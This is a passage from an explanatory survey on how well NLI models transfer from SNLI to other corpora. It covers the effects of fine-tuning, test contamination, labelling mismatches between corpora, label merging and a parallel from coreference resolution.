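Fine-tuning raised the SNLI scores of both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini but lowered their averages on the challenging sets, by 5.1 and 11.0 points respectively. On the easier sets, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.4 points and Gemini gained 2.2. The split between challenging and easier sets may exaggerate this contrast, because it was apparently based on the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's scores. A set on which fine-tuning hurt that model was thus more likely to count as challenging. Over all eleven sets, fine-tuning still lowered GPT-4o-mini's average by 4.3 points and Gemini's by 5.0.

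About two thirds of Gemini's loss on the challenging sets comes from two of them, COPA-NLI and the implied part of INLI. It lost between 3 and 7 points on ANLI and WANLI. Training on SNLI may have taught the model a stricter definition of "entailment", which could explain part of the 26-point fall on implied entailments.

MultiNLI is the only outside corpus on which both models clearly improved, by about 2 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5 to 6 for Gemini. It is also the only one whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers following nearly the same instructions as SNLI's, so what the models learned from SNLI was useful mainly on data collected that way.

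The source drop overstates how much fine-tuning hurt GPT-4o-mini's transfer. The model scored 26.7 points lower on ANLI's third round than on SNLI when prompted, and 37.1 points lower after fine-tuning. Of that 10.4-point increase, 7.5 points come from a higher SNLI score and only 3.0 from a lower ANLI score.

Fine-tuning may not be the whole cause of the losses either. The prompted models wrote out their reasoning before answering, whereas SNLI's training pairs contain only labels, so the fine-tuned models presumably answered immediately. Stacey and colleagues did not separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of omitting the reasoning. One hint is that GPT-4o-mini averaged between 59.6% and 59.7% on the challenging sets whether it trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 pairs. If training on SNLI had been steadily reducing the model's ability, more pairs should have done more harm. More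 pairs did do more harm on SciTail, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 69.7%.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on MultiNLI with in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt. Both methods received the same examples, and fine-tuning did better on both the same genre and other genres. These genres all belong to one corpus, so the result is consistent with the experiments of Stacey and colleagues, where fine-tuning also helped on pairs made in the same way as the training data. Fine-tuning seems to help across topics and styles but often hurts when the whole way of making the pairs changes.

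Ghosh and colleagues mostly used artificial languages, which no model can have seen before. They generated strings from an invented grammar, then changed one to five of its rules to produce languages increasingly different from the original. A model passed if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better on the original language, but the two methods did equally well on the altered ones, and both succeeded only on languages close to the original. These strings have no meaning, so the result is only loosely relevant to inference.

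Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, makes a much broader claim, that large language models do well on NLI in-domain but decline quickly outside it. He concludes that they rely on pattern recognition more than on deeper reasoning. The evidence he cites for the decline is mostly about BERT, including tests with corrupted inputs. His more recent source, a 2024 study of scientific texts, prompted two large language models, but its only out-of-domain figure is a drop of about 2 points for RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model. Stacey and colleagues' results support his claim better, but only for language models fine-tuned on one corpus, because a model that is only prompted has no training corpus for the task that could define what counts as in-domain.

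### Comparison with models trained on all of SNLI

Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned three encoder models, the family that includes BERT, on all of the roughly 550,000 SNLI training pairs. They compared these with three large language models fine-tuned on only 10,000 pairs. The third large language model was Cohere's Command R. The table omits the smallest encoder.

| Model | SNLI | ANLI, round 3 | WANLI | Challenging sets | Easier sets |
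|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 28.3% | 56.3% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1% | 37.1% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 55.4% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Command R | 91.1% | 52.9% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 61.5% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

The five SNLI scores are within 2 points of each other, but the averages on the challenging sets differ by up to 23 points. Someone choosing among these models by SNLI accuracy would have picked DeBERTa-large, which was second worst on the challenging sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research.

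The large language models do have an advantage, but it varies by dataset. About 70% of GPT-4o-mini's lead over DeBERTa-large on the challenging sets comes from ANLI, where encoders are at a disadvantage because its writers had to fool two of them, BERT and RoBERTa. On WANLI and both sections of MultiNLI, DeBERTa-large was about a point more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. The implied part of INLI is better evidence for the large language models, since nobody designed it against encoders and GPT-4o-mini led there by nearly 16 points.

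### Changing a small part of the training data

Companies that sell access to a model usually let customers supply training data but not change the training method. Stacey and colleagues therefore kept the training set at 10,000 pairs and replaced up to 500 per label. The replacements they tried were harder SNLI pairs, new pairs made by joining three hypotheses for the same premise, and pairs generated by GPT-4o-mini.

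| Replacement pairs | SNLI | Challenging sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Pairs the model was unsure about | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Pairs the model rated as difficult | 92.7% | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| Pairs the model got wrong | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Three hypotheses joined together | 92.6% | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Generated pairs, short and simple | 92.5% | 58.8% | 83.3% |
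| Generated pairs, long and complex | 92.3% | 60.9% | 82.2% |

The replacements changed SNLI accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so the in-domain score would have been useless for choosing among them. On the easier sets, the best and worst replacements were nearly 5 points apart.

Choosing harder pairs from SNLI helped a little on the challenging sets. The best method was to choose pairs the model was unsure about, which gained 1.5 points. The gain became statistically significant only when Stacey and colleagues raised the number of seeds from 5 to 20. Choosing pairs the model had misclassified did not work, probably because many of them had bad labels. The researchers disagreed with 54% of the labels in a sample of 50 such pairs, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data.

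Short generated pairs helped more on the easier sets, but about half of that gain came from SciTail. Fine-tuning had cut GPT-4o-mini's SciTail score from 84.6% to 72.6%, and the generated pairs raised it back to 81.7%, so much of the gain was accuracy that fine-tuning had lost. Training on pairs generated for MultiNLI's genres gave no higher accuracy on those genres than training on pairs about other topics.

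Long and complex generated pairs were the best compromise for GPT-4o-mini. They also raised Gemini's average on the challenging sets from 65.9% to 68.7%, but lowered Command R's by about one percentage point. None of the methods brought accuracy on those sets back to its level before fine-tuning, when GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.8% and Gemini 76.9% with prompting alone.

### The same pairs in informal English

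Moving a model to another corpus changes the topic, the style and often the meaning of the labels at once. Aluguvelly changed only the style, rewriting SNLI and MultiNLI validation pairs in three ways meant to leave the labels correct: slang ("gonna" for "going to"), emoji in place of common nouns and verbs, and a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" at the end of the hypothesis. A fourth version combined all three. He tested two encoders, ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large, which were fine-tuned on the original corpora, and GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted without examples.

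| Model and corpus | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | 87.9% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
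| GPT-4o-mini, MultiNLI | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 81.5% |

Slang did almost no harm. Emoji hurt ELECTRA's performance because its vocabulary does not contain them, so the model received a placeholder for unknown text. RoBERTa can represent any character, but it breaks emoji into several fragments, and its performance fell just as much on SNLI. Fillers often led ELECTRA to predict contradiction. For example, it labeled "boys play football deadass" as contradicting a premise about two boys playing football.

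Lost information explains very little of the drop in accuracy with emoji, although "man" and "boy" may become the same symbol. When Aluguvelly converted the emoji back into words, ELECTRA's accuracy on SNLI recovered to 88.7%, even though only 73% of the conversions restored the original word.

GPT-4o-mini lost the least in the combined version, 6.3 points on SNLI compared with 11.0 for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa was still slightly more accurate on the changed SNLI pairs, though the difference could be due to chance, and clearly more accurate on MultiNLI.

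Aluguvelly also trained the encoders on informal copies of the training pairs and reversed the substitutions before testing. On the combined SNLI pairs, ELECTRA scored 88.9% and RoBERTa 92.9%, well above GPT-4o-mini. But the training copies used the same substitutions as the test, so these scores are closer to in-domain scores and do not show how the models would handle slang or emoji outside his lists.

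### Where scores stand

Recent scores for large language models on these corpora are scattered across studies with other aims. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses parts of SNLI and MultiNLI to compare seven open reasoning models with the spread of human answers. Dikaios and colleagues attribute the scatter to a shift towards tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

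Accuracy on SNLI has barely moved since BERT reached 90.4% in 2018. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) reports about 91.6% for a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. The much larger Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 92.6% after fine-tuning. Prompted models score lower, between 82% and 88% in tests by Stacey and colleagues and by Aluguvelly. On MultiNLI, the same prompted models score between 82% and 85%, well below the 92.2% that a fine-tuned T5 reached in 2019.

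ANLI separates models better. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models on ANLI's third round and varied the number and length of the examples in the prompt. They report F1 scores averaged over the three labels.

| Model | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 60.5 | 64.1 |
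| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |

The larger model in each family scores 11 to 15 points higher than the smaller one. Phi-4-mini comes last here, although it nearly matched the best model on MultiNLI in the tests by Dikaios and colleagues. When prompted, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 67.1% accuracy on the same round, which is close to the best of these scores, though accuracy and F1 are slightly different measures.

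None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Stacey and colleagues tested a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and Perez and colleagues tested models with at most 30 billion parameters. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models, which may score above 67% on ANLI.

### When the model may have seen the test

Contamination means that material from a test was in a model's training data. For NLI, this can happen in several ways, with different consequences:

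- The model has read the premises. This is likely, because many come from public sources such as Wikipedia, and mostly harmless, because the sources contain neither the hypotheses nor the labels.
- The model has read test pairs with their labels, for example in a copy of the corpus on the web or in a paper that quotes examples. It may then remember the answer.
- The developer has trained the model on the corpus's training set, perhaps as one of many solved tasks. No test pair has leaked, but the model has learned the corpus's label boundaries and annotation artifacts.

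In the last case, a score that looks like transfer is in-domain accuracy, as with T5's result on MultiNLI after fine-tuning on SNLI.

Researchers with access to the training data can look for overlap. Madaan and colleagues searched theirs for 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive tokens, that also occurred in the test examples. Each example's contamination score was the share of its tokens that belonged to such a run. They then set a threshold, removed every example above it, and calculated

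estimated performance gain = accuracy on all examples − accuracy on the clean examples

Suppose a model remembers the answers to 20% of a test set and gets 70% of the rest right. It scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76% on the full set and 70% on the clean part, so the estimated gain is 6 points.

Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain on any of the five corpora and concluded that contamination does not explain high NLI scores, but their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They could only examine the two models they had trained themselves, not the released Llama and Mistral models whose scores they report. The smaller of the two was at chance on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS, so it had no high scores there that contamination could explain. On ANLI, nearly every example shared at least one 8-gram with the training data, probably because the premises are public text. This left too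 few clean examples for a reliable comparison at the strictest threshold.

The method can also miss a reworded test pair, and many SNLI hypotheses are barely long enough to contain eight tokens. More seriously, it searches only for test examples, so it would not reveal that a model had trained on the half a million labelled pairs in SNLI's training set.

Outsiders usually cannot search a large language model's training data, and a high score alone is poor evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on MultiNLI, because it did much better than their other models and came out six years after the corpus. But the other models also came out after MultiNLI, so the dates do not explain why Qwen did better, and it may just be a stronger model.

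Dates are more useful as evidence about memorisation when the test is newer than the model. Stacey and colleagues used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and INLI appeared in 2025. When prompted, the model scored 87.3% on INLI's ordinary pairs, which it can hardly have memorised, although some of the source texts may be older. Fine-tuning on SNLI lowered the score to 80.2%, so that loss did not come from forgetting leaked answers. This explanation is harder to exclude for ANLI, which has been public since 2019. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have trained on some of the outside test sets. Part of Gemini's prompted score of 79.7% on ANLI's first round could therefore come from memorised answers, and part of its 7-point fall after fine-tuning could come from forgetting them.

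## When two corpora do not ask the same question

A model that has learned SNLI's labels perfectly will still get a pair from another corpus wrong if that corpus labels such pairs differently. This is the main objection to reading low transfer accuracy as a failure of inference. If two corpora would label 10% of the test pairs differently, a model that has mastered one can score at most 90% on the other. The source drop and the target gap would then both include 10 points unrelated to how well the model infers.

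Researchers often assume that labels mean the same thing in different corpora. Zhang and colleagues gave special treatment to SciTail and the two-label corpora among their 14 test sets, and stated that the rest share the same label definitions. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) presents SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK as three benchmarks for one three-label task. The assumption is harmless in that study because it has training data from all three corpora, but it matters a lot when a model is trained on one corpus and tested on another.

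### Whether both sentences describe the same event

SNLI's writers knew that the premise and the hypothesis were about the same photo. SICK's annotators saw one example of each label instead of a definition, and nobody told them that the sentences came from pictures. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that SICK has a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the logical one. In one SICK pair, the premise is "The bunch of men are playing rugby on a muddy field" and the hypothesis is "Some men are idling". SICK labels the pair neutral, since different men could be idling elsewhere. BERT trained on MultiNLI predicted contradiction, which is reasonable if the men are the same.

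SICK does not apply the narrower notion consistently, though. A cowboy and a cowgirl each riding a horse around a barrel form a neutral pair, but a blond child and a dark-haired child each going down a slide form a contradiction. *NeuralLog* (2021), which describes a system combining neural networks with logical rules, gives a similar example. SICK's label is neutral for a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one, but contradiction for a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one. Either label is defensible, depending on whether the two sentences are about the same man. A model cannot tell from the sentences alone which reading SICK's annotators had in mind.

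Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, use "reference determinacy" to mean the assumption that the premise and hypothesis refer to the same context. In one SNLI example they give, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose "contradiction". Without the assumption, the label would probably be "neutral", because the man could be on another road. Annotators need an assumption like this, since otherwise only general facts could contradict each other. But it can fail in fact-checking, where a search system may return sentences about something else.

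To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues built a test set called REFNLI. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. They then ran a RoBERTa model trained on several NLI corpora and kept only sentences from the wrong Wikipedia page that the model had nevertheless labelled as entailing or contradicting the claim. From these they sampled 1,143 pairs and labelled them by hand:

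- 905 were neutral, because the sentence could not support or refute the claim on any reading.
- 135 were ambiguous, because the answer depended on what the sentence referred to.
- 66 were contradictions.
- 37 were entailments.

In one neutral pair, the claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the retrieved sentence is about prospective deposits of rare-earth elements. RoBERTa had classified this pair as a contradiction. In an ambiguous pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001, and the sentence dates the debut of an unnamed "he" to 2009.

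Chen and colleagues tested T5-large after training it on different corpora. They also prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, with eight examples. In the last column, guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

| Model | Neutral pairs labelled neutral | "Contradiction" answers that were right | Ranking of contradictions above other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on SNLI | 22% | 8% | 72 |
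| T5, trained on MultiNLI | 42% | 11% | 88 |
| T5, trained on ANLI | 67% | 19% | 92 |
| T5, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC | 54% | 16% | 91 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted | 90% | 37% | not available |

These error rates are higher than we should expect on ordinary search results, because a similar model had already misclassified, or nearly misclassified, every pair. The figures in the second column are low partly because real contradictions are rare in REFNLI. Even so, the model trained on SNLI treated most irrelevant sentences as relevant, which it had learned to do from SNLI.

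The last column helps distinguish a misplaced decision boundary from a lack of understanding. T5 trained on MultiNLI usually gave real contradictions a higher contradiction score than other pairs, so much of its error came from predicting contradiction too readily. T5 trained on SNLI ranked the pairs less accurately, so moving its boundary would help less.

Chen and colleagues also tried to weaken the assumption by changing the training data. They removed entailments and contradictions whose two sentences shared few words, since these were the most likely to depend on it. The five-corpus model then got 69% of neutral pairs right, up from 54%, but found 85% of contradictions, down from 92%. Its rankings of both labels improved by a point or less, so the filter mostly made the model more likely to predict "neutral".

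### Entailments that a text only implies

Corpora also differ in how much a reader may infer beyond what the text states. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) introduces INLI, which was built to cover entailments that require an extra step, such as applying knowledge of the world or of how people talk. In one premise, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party tonight, and Sophie replies, "I am too tired." The explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be too tired, and the implied one is that she would prefer not to go.

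Havaldar and colleagues trained T5 XXL on four older corpora and counted how many of INLI's entailments each version classified correctly. They also trained a classifier to estimate how many of the older corpora's own entailments were implied. Human annotators checked some of the classifier's decisions and agreed with 92% of them.

| Training corpus | Implied share of its entailments | Explicit INLI entailments accepted | Implied INLI entailments accepted |
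|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MultiNLI | 3.7% | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 90.5% | 52.5% |

Every hypothesis in this test is an entailment, so a score near 50% means only that the model accepted about half of them. Havaldar and colleagues compare such scores to random guessing, but the model may have rejected the others by a consistent rule. SNLI's instructions, as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) summarises them, called for an entailed hypothesis that is definitely true given the caption. The hypothesis that Sophie would prefer to stay at home is not definitely true, because she might want to go but feel unable to. A model that answers "neutral" could therefore be applying SNLI's definition correctly.

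The model trained on ANLI, which has the most implied entailments, also accepted the most implied entailments in INLI. But the model trained on SNLI accepted slightly fewer than the one trained on MultiNLI, even though SNLI's share of implied entailments is more than twice as large. The share in the training data therefore explains only part of how many a model accepts.

INLI's own convention may also favour some models. Gemini-Pro generated INLI's hypotheses, and the researchers validated only a subset by hand. This may be one reason Gemini 2.0 Flash, also a Google model, did much better when prompted than GPT-4o-mini on the implied entailments in the tests by Stacey and colleagues.

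### How common each label is

Even when two corpora use the same label definitions, the best guess in a doubtful case can differ between them, because it depends on how common each label is. SNLI's labels are nearly balanced. In SICK, 28.8% of pairs are entailments, 56.5% are neutral and 14.7% are contradictions, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Consider a SICK pair in which a snowboarder jumps off a snowy hill in one sentence and "off the snow" in the other. Suppose that a model trained on balanced labels gives entailment a probability of 0.50, neutral 0.40 and contradiction 0.10. It answers "entailment", but SICK's label is neutral. If pairs with the same label look alike in both corpora, the model can adjust for SICK's label shares by multiplying each probability by the share of that label:

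- Entailment: 0.50 × 0.288 = 0.144
- Neutral: 0.40 × 0.565 = 0.226
- Contradiction: 0.10 × 0.147 = 0.015

Dividing by the total gives 0.37, 0.59 and 0.04, so the best answer is now "neutral", although the model has learned nothing new about snowboarders or inference. A model trained on SICK makes this adjustment automatically because its training data contains more neutral pairs. Part of any target gap on SICK therefore comes from the SICK-trained model having learned the label shares.

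### Wrong labels and disputed labels

Some labels are mistakes. In SICK, the pair "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag" is labeled neutral, although the guitar pair, which has the same structure, is labeled a contradiction. One of these labels must be wrong, whichever convention one prefers. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a hand-corrected set of 3,016 SICK pairs, in which the correctors changed 409 labels, or 13.6%. They did not choose the pairs at random, so the rate for the whole corpus could be lower, but those 409 pairs alone are about 4% of SICK.

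Random mistakes in the target corpus lower the score of every model tested on it, including one trained on the same corpus. They therefore add to the source drop when the target corpus has more of them than the source corpus, but add little to the target gap. Systematic mistakes increase the target gap because a model trained on the target corpus can learn them.

Competent readers disagree on other pairs. Nie, Zhou and Bansal measured this disagreement with ChaosNLI, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020). They selected 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. To screen out careless answers, they gave every worker an entry test and then mixed easy pairs with known answers into the work.

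Many of the disagreements persisted. In one SNLI premise, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". Fifty of the new workers chose "entailment" and fifty chose "neutral". On other pairs, most of the new workers rejected the original label. In one of these, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was "entailment", by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose "neutral".

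The majority label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI pairs and 32% of the selected MultiNLI pairs. The changed pairs make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full validation sets. The next table compares accuracy on the selected pairs under the old and new labels. The RoBERTa model was fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI, while Madaan and colleagues prompted Llama. The last row shows the majority vote of a second crowd, which labelled 200 pairs from each corpus.

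| Answers from | SNLI, old labels | SNLI, new labels | MultiNLI, old labels | MultiNLI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 64.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Second crowd of 100 people | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |

On MultiNLI's old labels, RoBERTa did about as well as the second crowd, but on the new labels it did 22 points worse. RoBERTa had probably learned labelling tendencies of MultiNLI's workers that other readers do not share. It may have learned annotation artifacts, since one of the original five votes came from the hypothesis's writer, whose habits can reveal the intended label. All nine fine-tuned models that Nie, Zhou and Bansal tested did worse on MultiNLI's new labels than on the old ones, whereas five of the six models that Madaan and colleagues prompted did better. On SNLI, however, the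 fine-tuned models did better on the new labels.

Disputed pairs affect transfer when corpora contain different numbers of them or use different rules to choose their labels. SciTail requires more agreement between annotators than SNLI, so a model trained on SNLI and tested on SciTail is tested on fewer disputed pairs, which should make the test easier.

Much of the disagreement comes from the other mismatches. The ChaosNLI workers had no instruction to assume that both sentences described the same event. Chen and colleagues checked 500 ChaosNLI pairs from each corpus and found ambiguous references in nearly half. The majority label was neutral more often for these pairs than for the others. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) trace disagreement in SICK instead to the choice between common-sense and strictly logical inference. They relabelled the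 corpus with a scheme that separates the two.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also takes its human answers from ChaosNLI. Comparing a model with the full spread of answers avoids penalising it for choosing a label that 49 people chose when 51 chose another.

### Merging three labels into two

Some corpora have no separate label for contradiction, so a three-label model needs a rule for converting its output to "entailment" or "not entailment". The choice of rule can change the answer. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. If the researcher takes the most probable of the three labels, the answer is "entailment". If the researcher first adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction, the answer is "not entailment", with a probability of 0.60.

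McCoy and colleagues took the top label on HANS, while Zhang and colleagues added the neutral and contradiction probabilities on the corpora whose labels are "entailment" and "not entailment". For SciTail, which has only "entails" and "neutral", Zhang and colleagues used a third rule, dropping the probability of contradiction and rescaling the other two to add up to 1. In the example, entailment becomes 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53, so the answer on SciTail is "entails", although the same probabilities would give "not entailment" on RTE.

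| Entailment / neutral / contradiction | Take the top label | Add neutral and contradiction | Drop contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | Entailment | Not entailment | Entailment |
| 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.50 | Not entailment | Not entailment | Entailment |

The second row shows that, under the SciTail rule, a model that gives contradiction the highest probability can still end up with the answer "entails". The REFNLI results suggest that models trained on SNLI often predict contradiction for unrelated text, so the rule may have lowered some of the SciTail scores that Zhang and colleagues reported, including BERT's 64.2%.

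Taking the top label and adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities give different answers only when entailment is the most likely label but has a probability below one half. In those cases adding changes "entailment" to "not entailment", so it helps most on corpora where few pairs are entailments. Add-1, a test set about inserted adjectives, is 84.3% "not entailment". If the two rules differed on 10% of a model's answers, and the labels for those pairs had the same shares as in the whole corpus, adding would raise accuracy by 8.43 − 1.57 = 6.86 points. On RTE, where the labels are balanced, it would make almost no difference.

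Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities is the better rule if they are accurate, since a pair with a 60% chance of not being an entailment should not be labeled an entailment. But a researcher who sees only a prompted model's one-word answer doesn't have those probabilities and has to take the top label. A table that compares such a model with fine-tuned ones can therefore mix two rules.

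Merging also raises the baseline on other corpora, as it does on SNLI. The next table uses the label shares from Zhang and colleagues. "Random guess, merged" is the expected score of a model that picks one of three labels at random before the merge. For a corpus in which a share *e* of the pairs are entailments, it is

*e* × 1/3 + (1 − *e*) × 2/3

| Corpus | Entailment share | Most common label, three labels | Most common label, merged | Random guess, merged |
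|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 32.8% | 34.8% | 67.2% | 55.7% |
| SICK | 28.8% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 57.1% |
| CommitmentBank | 45.1% | 48.0% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Merging labels changes the baseline, so a fair source drop needs the same number of labels in the source and target scores. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an average over 14 test sets from a three-label SNLI score, but half of those test sets had only two labels. This probably made the drops look smaller than they would have with a merged SNLI score.

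Merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailment" removes one kind of mismatch. The rugby players, tortilla and race car examples all get that label, whether or not the sentences describe the same event. Merging doesn't resolve the example of Sophie and the party, where the disagreement is between entailment and neutral.

### The same problem in coreference resolution

In coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, researchers have measured how much definitions can matter. Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, compared seven English datasets and trained a system called LingMess on three of them. One text in PreCo, a dataset built from English exams, mentions that melting permafrost can destroy trees, and then that trees fall into holes and die. PreCo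 links the two mentions of "trees". OntoNotes, the best-known dataset, usually does not link general nouns like these, so a system trained on OntoNotes does not link them either.

Porada and colleagues therefore scored each kind of expression separately. The table gives F1 scores on PreCo's test set.

| Expressions in PreCo | Trained on PreCo | Trained on OntoNotes | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
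| All | 76.3 | 64.2 | 12.1 |
| General nouns ("trees") | 70.5 | 12.0 | 58.5 |
| Nouns that modify other nouns ("Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities") | 77.1 | 5.0 | 72.1 |
| Descriptions after "is" ("he is the teacher") | 63.7 | 0.8 | 62.9 |

These are the expressions the two datasets treat differently, and the gap for them is five to six times as large as the overall gap. The pattern also holds in the reverse transfer. OntoNotes contains only 12 linked expressions of the "he is the teacher" kind, but the system trained on PreCo predicted 1,158. Porada and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, though scores as low as 0.8 are hard to explain except by this difference between the datasets.

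Definitions can even change which system scores higher. LinkAppend, a larger system, beat LingMess on four of five outside datasets but lost on LitBank, 64.3 to 65.5. LitBank marks only certain kinds of expression, and LingMess tends to find fewer expressions, so LingMess may have won by missing expressions that LitBank ignores. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) again gives competing definitions and inconsistent rankings as reasons to doubt broad conclusions from such tests.

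Different definitions do not explain every drop in score between corpora. OntoGUM follows OntoNotes' guidelines, yet LingMess trained on OntoNotes scored 80.9 on OntoNotes and only 66.7 on OntoGUM. Porada and colleagues suspect that annotators applied the guidelines differently to nested expressions such as "the bed itself". But OntoGUM has only two annotated examples of that kind among 2,707 expressions, so they can explain little of the 14-point drop.

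### How much of a drop mismatch can explain

Researchers can estimate the size of a mismatch most directly by relabeling a sample of the target corpus under the source corpus's instructions. If 30 of 300 labels change, the two sets of instructions produce different labels for about 10% of pairs, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The mismatch would then account for most of a 12-point drop in accuracy on the target corpus, but not most of a 30-point drop.

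*Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) translated SICK into Japanese and relabelled it, this time telling annotators that both sentences describe the same situation. About 16% of the Japanese pairs are contradictions and 62% are neutral, compared with 15% and 57% in the original. BERT's accuracy drops by 33.5 points from SNLI to SICK. The same-event assumption alone could cause a drop that large only if it turned roughly a third of SICK's pairs into contradictions. The Japanese labels suggest that its effect is much smaller, although translation also changed some labels, and the Japanese annotators may have applied the instruction less strictly than SNLI's writers did.

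Another check is to show the model a few labelled pairs from the target corpus. So few pairs can hardly teach inference, so a large improvement suggests that the two corpora follow different labelling conventions. A single example greatly helped the base models that Madaan and colleagues tested, but it also showed them the answer format. Comparing examples from the target corpus with an equal number from the source corpus would separate the two effects, because both sets show the format but only the target examples show the target's convention.

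Human accuracy across corpora sets a ceiling on what to expect from a model. The ChaosNLI workers had somewhat different instructions from the original annotators, and their majority vote changed at least 3.8% of SNLI's labels and 5.1% of MultiNLI's. The true figures are probably a little higher, because Nie, Zhou and Bansal relabelled only the most disputed pairs. A model that lost about 5 points between two such corpora would do no worse than people. Apart from BERT, the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested had target gaps of 16 to 22 points between SNLI and MultiNLI.

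Differing definitions are a less plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy between SNLI and MultiNLI than between any other pair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that the two datasets' instructions differed only in small adjustments for genre, yet accuracy fell. Similar instructions can still produce different labels, though. Someone writing about a photo caption tends to picture a single scene, which may be why T5 trained on SNLI was much worse at recognising irrelevant sentences in REFNLI than T5 trained on MultiNLI.

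But the two corpora's labels can't conflict very often, because larger models trained on one later did well on the other. The largest T5 that Gupta and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 90.2% on SNLI. If the corpora had conflicting labels for 20% of SNLI's pairs, a model that followed MultiNLI's conventions could not have scored much above 80%. So most of the older models' drop in accuracy between SNLI and MultiNLI must have had other causes, such as artifacts and weak inference.

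## Running a fair comparison between models

Differences in labelling affect every model in a table. Comparisons between two models can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to the corpora, because each score depends on how researchers trained the model, which version they kept and how many pairs they tested it on. These choices often affect transfer accuracy much more than in-domain accuracy, so similar in-domain scores do not show that a comparison is fair.

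### One recipe, many scores

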